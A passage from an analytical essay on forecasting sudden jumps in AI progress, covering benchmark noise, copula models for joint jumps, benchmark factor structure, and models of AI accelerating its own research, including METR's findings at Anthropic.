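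Even taken at face value, the rise is well short of a one-year jump. The record rose from 150.3 on 9 November 2025 to 174 on 9 November 2026, a gain of 23.7 points compared with the 14.2 expected from the trend. The excess equals about eight months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 nine days after the starting date, and the excess is less than six months if measured from then.

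### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to measure AI and the other technologies over windows of the same length to decide whether AI is unusually noisy. Farmer and Lafond's transistor series has 38 yearly values, enough to include booms, slumps and changes of method, whereas the ECI has little more than three and a half years of data since GPT-4. Cutting the older series into three-year pieces would show how often a technology looks smooth by chance. If the noise were normally distributed and the true ratio were 0.8, about 13% of these pieces would give an estimate of 0.3 or less, even if the drift were known.

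Researchers should choose the starting date by a rule that doesn't depend on the shape of the trend, such as the first year with enough benchmarks. If they restart the AI series after a break, they should restart the others after their breaks too. The AI series should use each year's best new model rather than the ECI record, because the record includes only the best model to date, while a yearly average cost includes mediocre products and bad years. Corrections for measurement error should also apply to the cost data, since many of the old figures are rough estimates.

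The hardest requirement to meet is the time needed to collect enough data. Researchers need about eight yearly changes to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI is twice as noisy as a typical technology, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The ECI will have that many in 2031, counting from GPT-4. Detecting noise that is only 50% higher takes about 19 changes. More frequent measurements help only if the errors in successive scores are small or well understood, and these errors are currently about as large as the surprises. Even a precise ratio for AI would not be enough to show that its progress is unusually noisy, because the ratios for other fast technologies differ from one another by a factor of two.

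Forecasters can test sooner whether the latest surprise lasts. If it fades, the record should be about 182 on 9 November 2027, based on the line fitted to the first 13 reasoning models. If it is permanent and the old drift continues, the record should be near 189. One year is too short to distinguish reliably between the two, because the random walk's prediction has a standard deviation of almost six points. Still, a result close to 182 would favour the smooth trend, and one well above 189 would suggest that the trend has changed.

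## Combining correlated measures into the odds of a broad jump

The methods so far give the chance of a jump in one measure at a time. A **broad jump** of J years occurs when several measures each exceed their own trend by at least J years of progress in the same period. At recent rates, a three-year broad jump in the ECI and METR's time horizon would put the ECI at least 42 points above its trend and the time horizon at about 330 times its trend value or more.

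Suppose three measures each have a 1% yearly chance of a three-year jump. If the jumps are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the measures always jump together, it is 1%. The two differ by a factor of 10,000, so the correlation between the measures matters more here than the exact chance for each one.

A broad jump, in which several measures jump together, can't be more likely than a jump in whichever of those measures is least likely to jump. Because chips and power are scarce, there is almost no chance of a three-year jump in training compute in the coming year. A forecaster who requires compute to jump along with the benchmarks will therefore get a probability close to zero, however strongly the benchmarks are correlated with each other.

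### Why the levels mislead

Any two rising series have correlated levels. Suppose two series each gain one unit a year for ten years, with independent noise around their lines that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their levels have a correlation of about 0.97, even though their deviations from trend are uncorrelated. A forecaster who used the 0.97 would wrongly conclude that a jump in one series almost guarantees a jump in the other.

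Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. It warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

The correlation that matters for a broad jump is between surprises. To estimate it:

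1. Remove each series' trend. For a random walk, subtract the drift from each yearly change. For noise around a fixed trend, use the gaps from the line. The gaps are a poor choice for random walks, because a lead lasts for years and two unrelated series can easily stay above their lines together.
2. Align the dates. If one series runs from March to March and the other from September to September, their yearly changes share only six months, and a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4.
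3. Correlate the surprises.
4. Correct for measurement error, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

For yearly changes with independent errors, the correction uses the volatility K and the error s of each series:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂), where R = K² ÷ (K² + 2s²)

With a volatility of 0.8 and an error of 0.5 in both series, R is 0.56. A true correlation of 0.8 then appears as 0.45, and dividing 0.45 by 0.56 recovers the true value. If the two series share errors, for example because the same faulty software ran both tests, those errors raise the observed correlation. The forecaster then has to subtract the covariance of the errors before applying the correction.

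AI series are too short to estimate the correlation between measures precisely. With six yearly changes, as in the training-compute record since 2019, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Twelve changes would narrow it to between 0.42 and 0.94.

### Two ways to join the tails

Even if forecasters know the correlation between several series exactly, they also need a copula to estimate the odds that the series will all have an extreme year together. A copula is a rule for how often extreme years coincide, whatever the tail of each series on its own.

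In a normal copula, each surprise is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, both normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared part accounts for 80% of each surprise's variance. As the threshold becomes more extreme, the shared part is less likely to be large enough to push both series past it.

After drawing the surprises, a Student copula adds a step: it multiplies them all by the same random factor, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. A large factor makes every measure volatile in the same year, so extreme surprises tend to coincide. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from this construction and builds versions that treat the measures less uniformly. One version is skewed, which would suit AI because records can't fall, whereas the plain Student copula makes joint slumps as likely as joint leaps.

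**Tail dependence** is the probability that one series has an extreme surprise given that another has one, in the limit of ever rarer extremes. For a normal copula it is zero at any correlation below 1. For a Student copula, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives

tail dependence = 2 × T(−√[(ν + 1) × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)])

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, ρ is the correlation and T is the cumulative probability of a Student distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the expression under the root is 4 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.444, and its root is 0.667. A Student variable with 4 degrees of freedom falls below −0.667 with a probability of 0.27, so the tail dependence is 0.54. When one measure has an extreme year, the other has one slightly more than half the time.

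Two measures with a tail dependence of zero can still be dependent at the thresholds people care about, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* also notes. At a correlation of 0.8 and a 1% threshold, a normal copula gives a 38% chance that the second measure jumps if the first does. The table shows the chance that two measures jump together, with ν = 3 for the Student copula.

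| Correlation | Each 1%, normal | Each 1%, Student | Each 1 in 10,000, normal | Each 1 in 10,000, Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 86,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 18,000 |

If two measures have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a 1% chance of jumping, switching from a normal to a Student copula makes a joint jump only 1.5 times as likely. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the switch makes a joint jump 3 times as likely at that correlation and 13 times as likely at a correlation of 0.5. For 1% events, two uncorrelated measures under a Student copula jump together about as often as two measures with a correlation of 0.5 under a normal copula. For 1 in 10,000 events, the uncorrelated pair jumps together about five times as often as the correlated pair.

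With three measures, it also matters how many have to jump. Here each has a 1% chance, and every pair has the same correlation.

| Link between the measures | All three jump | At least two jump | At least one jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in a million | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.8 | 0.22% | 0.68% | 2.1% |
| Student copula, correlation 0.8 | 0.41% | 0.85% | 1.7% |
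| Move as one | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.8, relaxing the definition of a broad jump from three measures to two raises the probability two- or threefold, more than switching copulas does. Forecasters should therefore fix the definition before they calculate the probability. They can't choose the copula from AI data, because at the same correlation a century of yearly observations on two measures would contain an average of only 0.4 joint jumps under the normal copula and 0.6 under the Student copula.

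### One factor behind the benchmarks

Because the series are so short, the best available evidence comes from comparing models with one another. Researchers tabulate many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a few dimensions that explain most of the differences. In principal-component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Factor analysis models the scores as the result of a shared cause plus a separate error term for each benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal components have no such term and treat measurement error as shared ability.

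Most of these studies find one dominant dimension. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in standard tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a general factor explained 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component of 79% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Both 2026 studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate datasets would be.

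The number of smaller dimensions depends on the method as well as the data. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Zhu, a 2026 study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks found eight. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. A second, borderline component favoured computer-use and other multi-step tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. It was named after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored highest on it.

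Much of the shared dimension is simply that newer models are better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a line through each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed what was left. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. For n benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is

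[1 + (n − 1) × r] ÷ n

so a fall from 90% to 77% means that the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data can't say whether release date explains almost none of the factor or nearly half of it.

The shared dimension may also be weakening. Krakauer grouped models by release date and found that the first component of their scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% from September 2024. Krakauer treats the result as provisional, and the last group has only four models. By then the best models were also scoring near the maximum on some of the tests, where the remaining differences are largely error.

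### Across models and over time

A factor that explains why some models score higher than others doesn't necessarily explain surprises over time. Suppose every developer sells a large model and a small one, and the small one is worse at both mathematics and programming. The two scores will be highly correlated across models in any year. But the best mathematics score could jump in one year and the best programming score in another, with no correlation between their surprises. Controlling for release date doesn't solve this, because large and small models released in the same month still differ on every test.

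Zhu cites a result that shows the same gap between rankings and growth. In a price index built from benchmark scores, removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions that had leaked into training data) left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it moved the index by 0.49 log units a year.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so any improvement in it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of the abilities. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

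A broad jump would be much more likely in a deep world, where a breakthrough would reach every measure, than in a contingent world, where a breakthrough in programming would stay in programming. A broad jump in a contingent world would need either several breakthroughs in one year or a sudden rise in total spending. Reasoning models fall somewhere in between, since three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated after these models appeared, but the fourth, WeirdML, did not.

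To measure the correlation between surprises directly, researchers would take the best score on each benchmark at fixed dates, subtract the expected gain and correlate the remainders. Until someone has enough data for that, the correlation of 0.71 across models is a reasonable guess for the high end of the range, but not an estimate of the correlation between surprises.

### Shared causes

A correlation estimated from ordinary years can also miss the most important causes of a broad jump. For example, if half of each measure's 1% chance of a jump comes from rare events that lift every measure, and half from events specific to that measure, the chance of a broad jump is about 0.5%, even if the measures are uncorrelated in every other year. Forecasters should therefore ask what could move several measures at once.

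A much larger training run is the simplest cause of a broad jump, since more compute tends to improve performance on most tasks. Physical capacity limits the size of the run, and building that capacity gives some warning. A new training method is harder to anticipate. It can also spread quickly, because leading developers train similar systems and can copy one another's methods. Its effects may be strongest on tasks where computers can check the answers.

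One contaminated data source can raise scores on several benchmarks without any gain in capability. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Adding more public benchmarks does little to prevent this if their questions come from the same websites. Forecasters can check an apparent broad jump against private tests, or against tasks written after the models finished training.

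### Counting the same progress twice

Benchmark scores are largely the result of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the three measures are not separate pieces of evidence. In the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability depends only on the logarithm of compute and the quality of the methods.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute, their product, grows 15-fold. If compute and efficiency both jump three years ahead of trend, effective compute does too. If those two jumps are independent and each has a 1% chance, the probability that all three measures jump is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by another 1% for effective compute would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

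Adding the three chances also does not give the probability of a jump in capability. In this example, a three-year jump in efficiency alone puts effective compute only 1.2 years ahead, and a three-year jump in compute alone puts it 1.8 years ahead.

The better method is to combine the inputs first. In logarithms the drifts add up to 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. The volatility of the sum is

K² = K₁² + K₂² + 2 × ρ × K₁ × K₂

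where K₁ and K₂ are the volatilities of the two inputs and ρ is the correlation between their surprises. If both inputs have a noise-to-drift ratio of 0.8 and the noise is normal, the yearly chance of a one-year jump in effective compute is:

- 0.9% at a correlation of −0.5
- 4% at 0
- 8% at 0.5
- 11% at 1

A negative correlation between growth in training compute and gains in the ECI is plausible. In 2024 nobody broke the training-compute record, but the ECI record rose by more than 16 points, its largest annual gain so far, as developers introduced reasoning models. In 2025 the compute record rose tenfold and the ECI gained about 12 points. Two years of data are weak evidence, but developers who can't get more chips have a reason to work harder on methods.

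Some of the correlation comes from how researchers build the series. They often calculate efficiency as the part of performance that compute doesn't explain. If they overestimate a model's compute by half, they underestimate its efficiency by a third, so these errors create a negative correlation between the two. Epoch AI also estimates some undisclosed training runs from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be evidence that compute and scores move together.

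To estimate the odds of a broad jump in what AI can do, forecasters should use only measures of output, preferably ones that don't share tasks. If two such measures each have a 1% chance of jumping in a given year, and the correlation between them is 0.5 to 0.8, the two copulas give a probability between 0.13% and 0.56% that both jump in the same year. The correlations are a judgement, and if the surprises were independent, the probability would fall to 0.01%.

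## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The noise model assumes a fixed drift, which means that progress doesn't affect the rate of later progress. That is reasonable for beer or polystyrene, which don't help chemists make better versions of them. But AI developers now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this already speeds up the company's work. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the drift could rise, and that rise couldn't be predicted from past volatility.

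### A growth equation with feedback

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Two equations then describe the loop:

- software level = (total research done so far)^r
- research done per year = c × software level

The exponent r is the return to research. Each time total research doubles, the software doubles r times. The constant c sets the starting speed.

If r is 1, doubling total research also doubles the software's efficiency. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the better software works twice as fast, so it takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, doubling total research less than doubles efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time.

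The table shows how many times better the software becomes in each year. Every case starts at a speed that would double it annually.

| Year | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.07 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 12.7 |
| Total after 5 years | 8.4 | 32 | 51 | 1,060 |

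At a return of 1.3, the gain in year five equals 3.7 years of progress at the starting rate, a jump of 2.7 years. The equation reaches infinity after six and a quarter years, so something it leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth before then. At a return of 1.07, growth also keeps accelerating, but the first one-year jump doesn't come until year twelve. Self-sustaining acceleration can therefore be far too slow to produce a sudden jump.

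These paths contain no noise. A forecaster who fitted a drift and volatility to the first three years of the last column would get a noise-to-drift ratio of 0.22, which would make the trend look very smooth. The gain in year five would then be almost eight standard deviations above the fitted drift.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli doubts that a single return can describe AI research, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

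The tasks depend on one another, so slow ones hold up the rest. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers can keep accelerating only if both of these returns exceed one:

- efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ growth in research input
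- capability returns = k × s × time-horizon growth ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in research input]

Tadepalli gets an efficiency of 1.07 by dividing the pooled growth rate of 0.92 log units a year by the growth in staff at leading developers, 0.86.

The capability calculation is less direct, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, which has grown by 1.93 log units a year since 2023. An estimated 46% of that growth (s) comes from software and the rest from extra compute. The parameter k describes how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. At its central value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another, at 0.61. These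 values give a capability return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of draws above one | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. Only the capability return did so in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. That first figure is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

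Efficiency growth matters most, since knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1-fold growth a year would give an efficiency return of 0.86, while Epoch AI's tenfold would give 2.7. The denominator of the efficiency return, growth in research input, is also open to dispute. Counting the compute used for experiments as a research input would raise that growth from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency return to 0.80.

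The capability return looks safer, but its central value depends on k, which Tadepalli estimated from just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the return to 1.4. If research tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the return is 1.3 even with the original k. With both changes, the return falls to about 0.5.

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute needed to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace compute for experiments. One of its two methods gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. The other gives about zero, in which case a million extra AI researchers would spend most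 of their time waiting for compute. Tadepalli's model also leaves out possibilities that would make acceleration more likely, including AI with better research judgement than any human and the complete automation of research.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Earlier calibrations assumed that research was already fully automated, so they needed only one return. According to Tadepalli's comparison, Eth and Davidson (2025) put it between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. A study of computer chess gives a lower figure, 0.83. These estimates suggest that fully automated research could either accelerate or slow down, though most of the central values favour acceleration.

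Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is strong enough already. They multiplied three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They put the last number at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

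To estimate AI's actual effect on productivity, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. The newer models scored about 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when Anthropic launched its coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect each new point to have a growing effect.

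This conclusion also depends on the rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. The results of both papers therefore depend largely on the same unknown rate. However, Tadepalli calculates whether growth would eventually accelerate, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop so far.

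Two of the paper's researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop can also produce a short burst of progress without sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which AI might improve very quickly, but only by a factor of two. Fast progress could also be limited to tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. A burst may still be enough to count as a jump. If it brings three extra years of progress on a benchmark within one year, it is a three-year jump even if growth then returns to normal.

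### Measuring AI's contribution

Much of the public evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR gives reasons to doubt answers this high. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that would make AI's contribution look smaller.

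Measures of output and AI use are also imperfect guides to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but the company said this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This figure measures the company's use of AI rather than the speed of its research.

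To measure automation more systematically, Anthropic's researchers divided the company's model development into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, as Tadepalli describes. By this index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks became more automated. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't translate directly into speed, because the less automated tasks may hold up the others. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold speed-up.

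OpenAI claimed in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),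 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain.

A year at 1.9 times the old speed brings 0.9 extra years of progress, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.8. Anthropic has therefore come close to a one-year jump on its own index. Earlier estimates of the speed-up were lower, at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in that for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise stayed the same.

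METR's result is uncertain. Its overall range for the speed-up on well-defined tasks is wide, from 1.3 to 3. Infobae reports that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to a summary by Globaia, other causes probably also played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that some METR researchers disagreed about the findings.

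METR found that AI still works mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates are taken literally, research effort doubled, which would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

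### The case for keeping the stationary model

Older technologies had feedback too. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and cheap solar modules created the sales that paid for cheaper ones. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors already include the effects of such feedback, along with any changes of speed in their 53 series, so a forecaster who uses those errors is allowing for some feedback.

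But the errors reflect feedback only at its past strength. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the effect of existing technology on new discoveries has been well below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, so we can't learn from those industries what happens when the feedback is stronger. The sample of 53 technologies is also too small to rule out rare cases. Even if AI were a random draw from the same group, and none of the 53 had a self-sustaining acceleration, the rule of three would still allow a probability of almost 6% per technology.

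Defenders can also point to the steadiness of the ECI. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record-setting models stayed within about two months of a straight line, even though developers were using AI more every month. If feedback were strong, one would expect the trend to bend upwards.

This counts against a large effect before mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about what comes next. In the growth table, a return of 1.3 raises first-year progress by only 9%. On a trend of 14.2 ECI points a year, that is 1.3 points, about the measurement error of a single score. Public scores also appear late, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. The records of September and November 2026 were above the line, and METR's data from inside Anthropic suggest a larger change.

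An acceleration in the trend wouldn't prove that AI was speeding up AI research, either. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came when AI was doing little AI research. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of what caused an acceleration, as well as how fast progress is.

AI Impacts provides a broader defence. It reviewed the main arguments for expecting an unusually large jump around the development of human-level AI, and found none convincing enough to raise the odds above the low base rate for other technologies. Besides the argument that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, it considered these:

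| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Small changes from apes to humans brought enormous success | Evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at, and much of the success may come from language and shared inventions |
| Developers can copy a finished AI system at once | The same is true of all software, and each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program |
| AI may bring new abilities that start at a high level | An important new ability would normally also show up in an older, broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit |
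| AI that matches humans at everything will far exceed them at some things | New technology usually takes over tasks a few at a time |
| AI that improves AI could set off an explosion | Feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate |

The replies about copying and new abilities are strong. A jump in what people can do with AI needs a system much better than the one before it, not just many copies. The reply about feedback is weaker now than when AI Impacts wrote it. AI Impacts said it would find the feedback argument strong if there were good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and if quantitative models of the current relationships suggested very fast growth. Forecasters now have such models. Tadepalli's results include both acceleration and slowdown, so they are inconclusive, but they are evidence specific to AI and justify moving away from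 the base rate.

### Adding feedback to the noise estimate

A forecaster can keep the noise model and add feedback as a second possibility:

P(jump) = (1 − q) × noise estimate + q × feedback estimate

Here q is the probability that strong feedback takes hold during the forecast period. The noise estimate is the probability of a jump without strong feedback, and the feedback estimate is the probability of a jump with it.

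Suppose the noise estimate for a three-year jump next year is 1 in 10,000, close to the normal-noise figure at a ratio of 0.8. If q is 1% and strong feedback would bring such a jump half the time, the total is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.51%

Feedback accounts for 98% of this total. If a better fit put the chance of a jump from noise alone at one in a million, the total would still be 0.50%. Feedback would account for half the total even if it produced a three-year jump only 1% of the time.

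The next table repeats the calculation with a feedback estimate of 50%. The two higher noise estimates come from normal noise with uncertain volatility and from the power law.

| Noise estimate | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.64% | 5.1% |
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.1% |

The choice of tail hardly matters when q is 10%. When q is 1%, feedback accounts for about 78% of the total in the middle row but only 30% in the last row, so a heavy tail is still worth modelling carefully.

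The 50% is only an example, and the right value depends heavily on the forecast period. A three-year jump means averaging four times the old speed over a year, and METR estimates that Anthropic is at about twice the old speed. Suppose a series has reached 1.9 times its original speed and follows the growth equation with a return of 1.3. The next year would average 2.3 times the original speed, a jump of 1.3 years. The year that averages four times the original speed would begin in 14 months, or in about five and a half years if the return were 1.07. If acceleration is smooth, the feedback estimate for a three-year jump may therefore be close to zero for the coming year but substantial for some year within the next five.

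Forecasters should estimate the noise from data that end before strong feedback begins. Otherwise the faster years raise both the estimated drift and the estimated volatility, and part of the feedback is counted twice. All jumps should also be measured against the same original trend, because a year of progress is a larger gain once the drift has risen.

Statistical models in which the drift itself changes solve part of this problem. In one common version, the drift changes by a small random amount every year. If the drift starts at 1, its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the ordinary volatility is 0.3, the typical five-year forecast error rises from 0.7 to 1.6 log units. But the one-year error rises only from 0.30 to 0.36, and with normal noise a jump of three years' progress next year remains practically impossible. Another version can produce large jumps by allowing sudden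 switches between a slow and a fast regime, but the forecaster has to assume a speed for a regime that may not have occurred yet.

For the same reason, q can't be estimated from the noise. Volatility measures surprises around the drift that existed while humans did most of the research, so it contains no information about what happens when AI takes over more of it. The cases are also hard to tell apart in early data. In the growth table, the first-year gain is 0.61 log units at returns of 0.7 and 0.76 at returns of 1.3. With a volatility of 0.3, that difference is half a typical yearly surprise, so the acceleration is well under way by the time the difference is obvious.

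A forecaster has to estimate q from other evidence, such as the effect of better models on research speed, the supply of compute for experiments and the judgement of people who follow the field. In a METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records on many kinds of question, gave 8%. Spread evenly over four years, those figures are about 5% and 2% a year. A tripling would bring only two extra years of progress in a year, so not every tripling would include a three-year jump. If one in four did, the total chance of a jump would be between 0.5% and 1.3% a year, compared with 0.01% from the noise alone.

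METR's investigation came after those forecasts and gives a reason to raise q. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. Forecasters should state q separately from the noise estimate, so that they can revise it as evidence about this acceleration changes and readers who disagree can substitute their own value.
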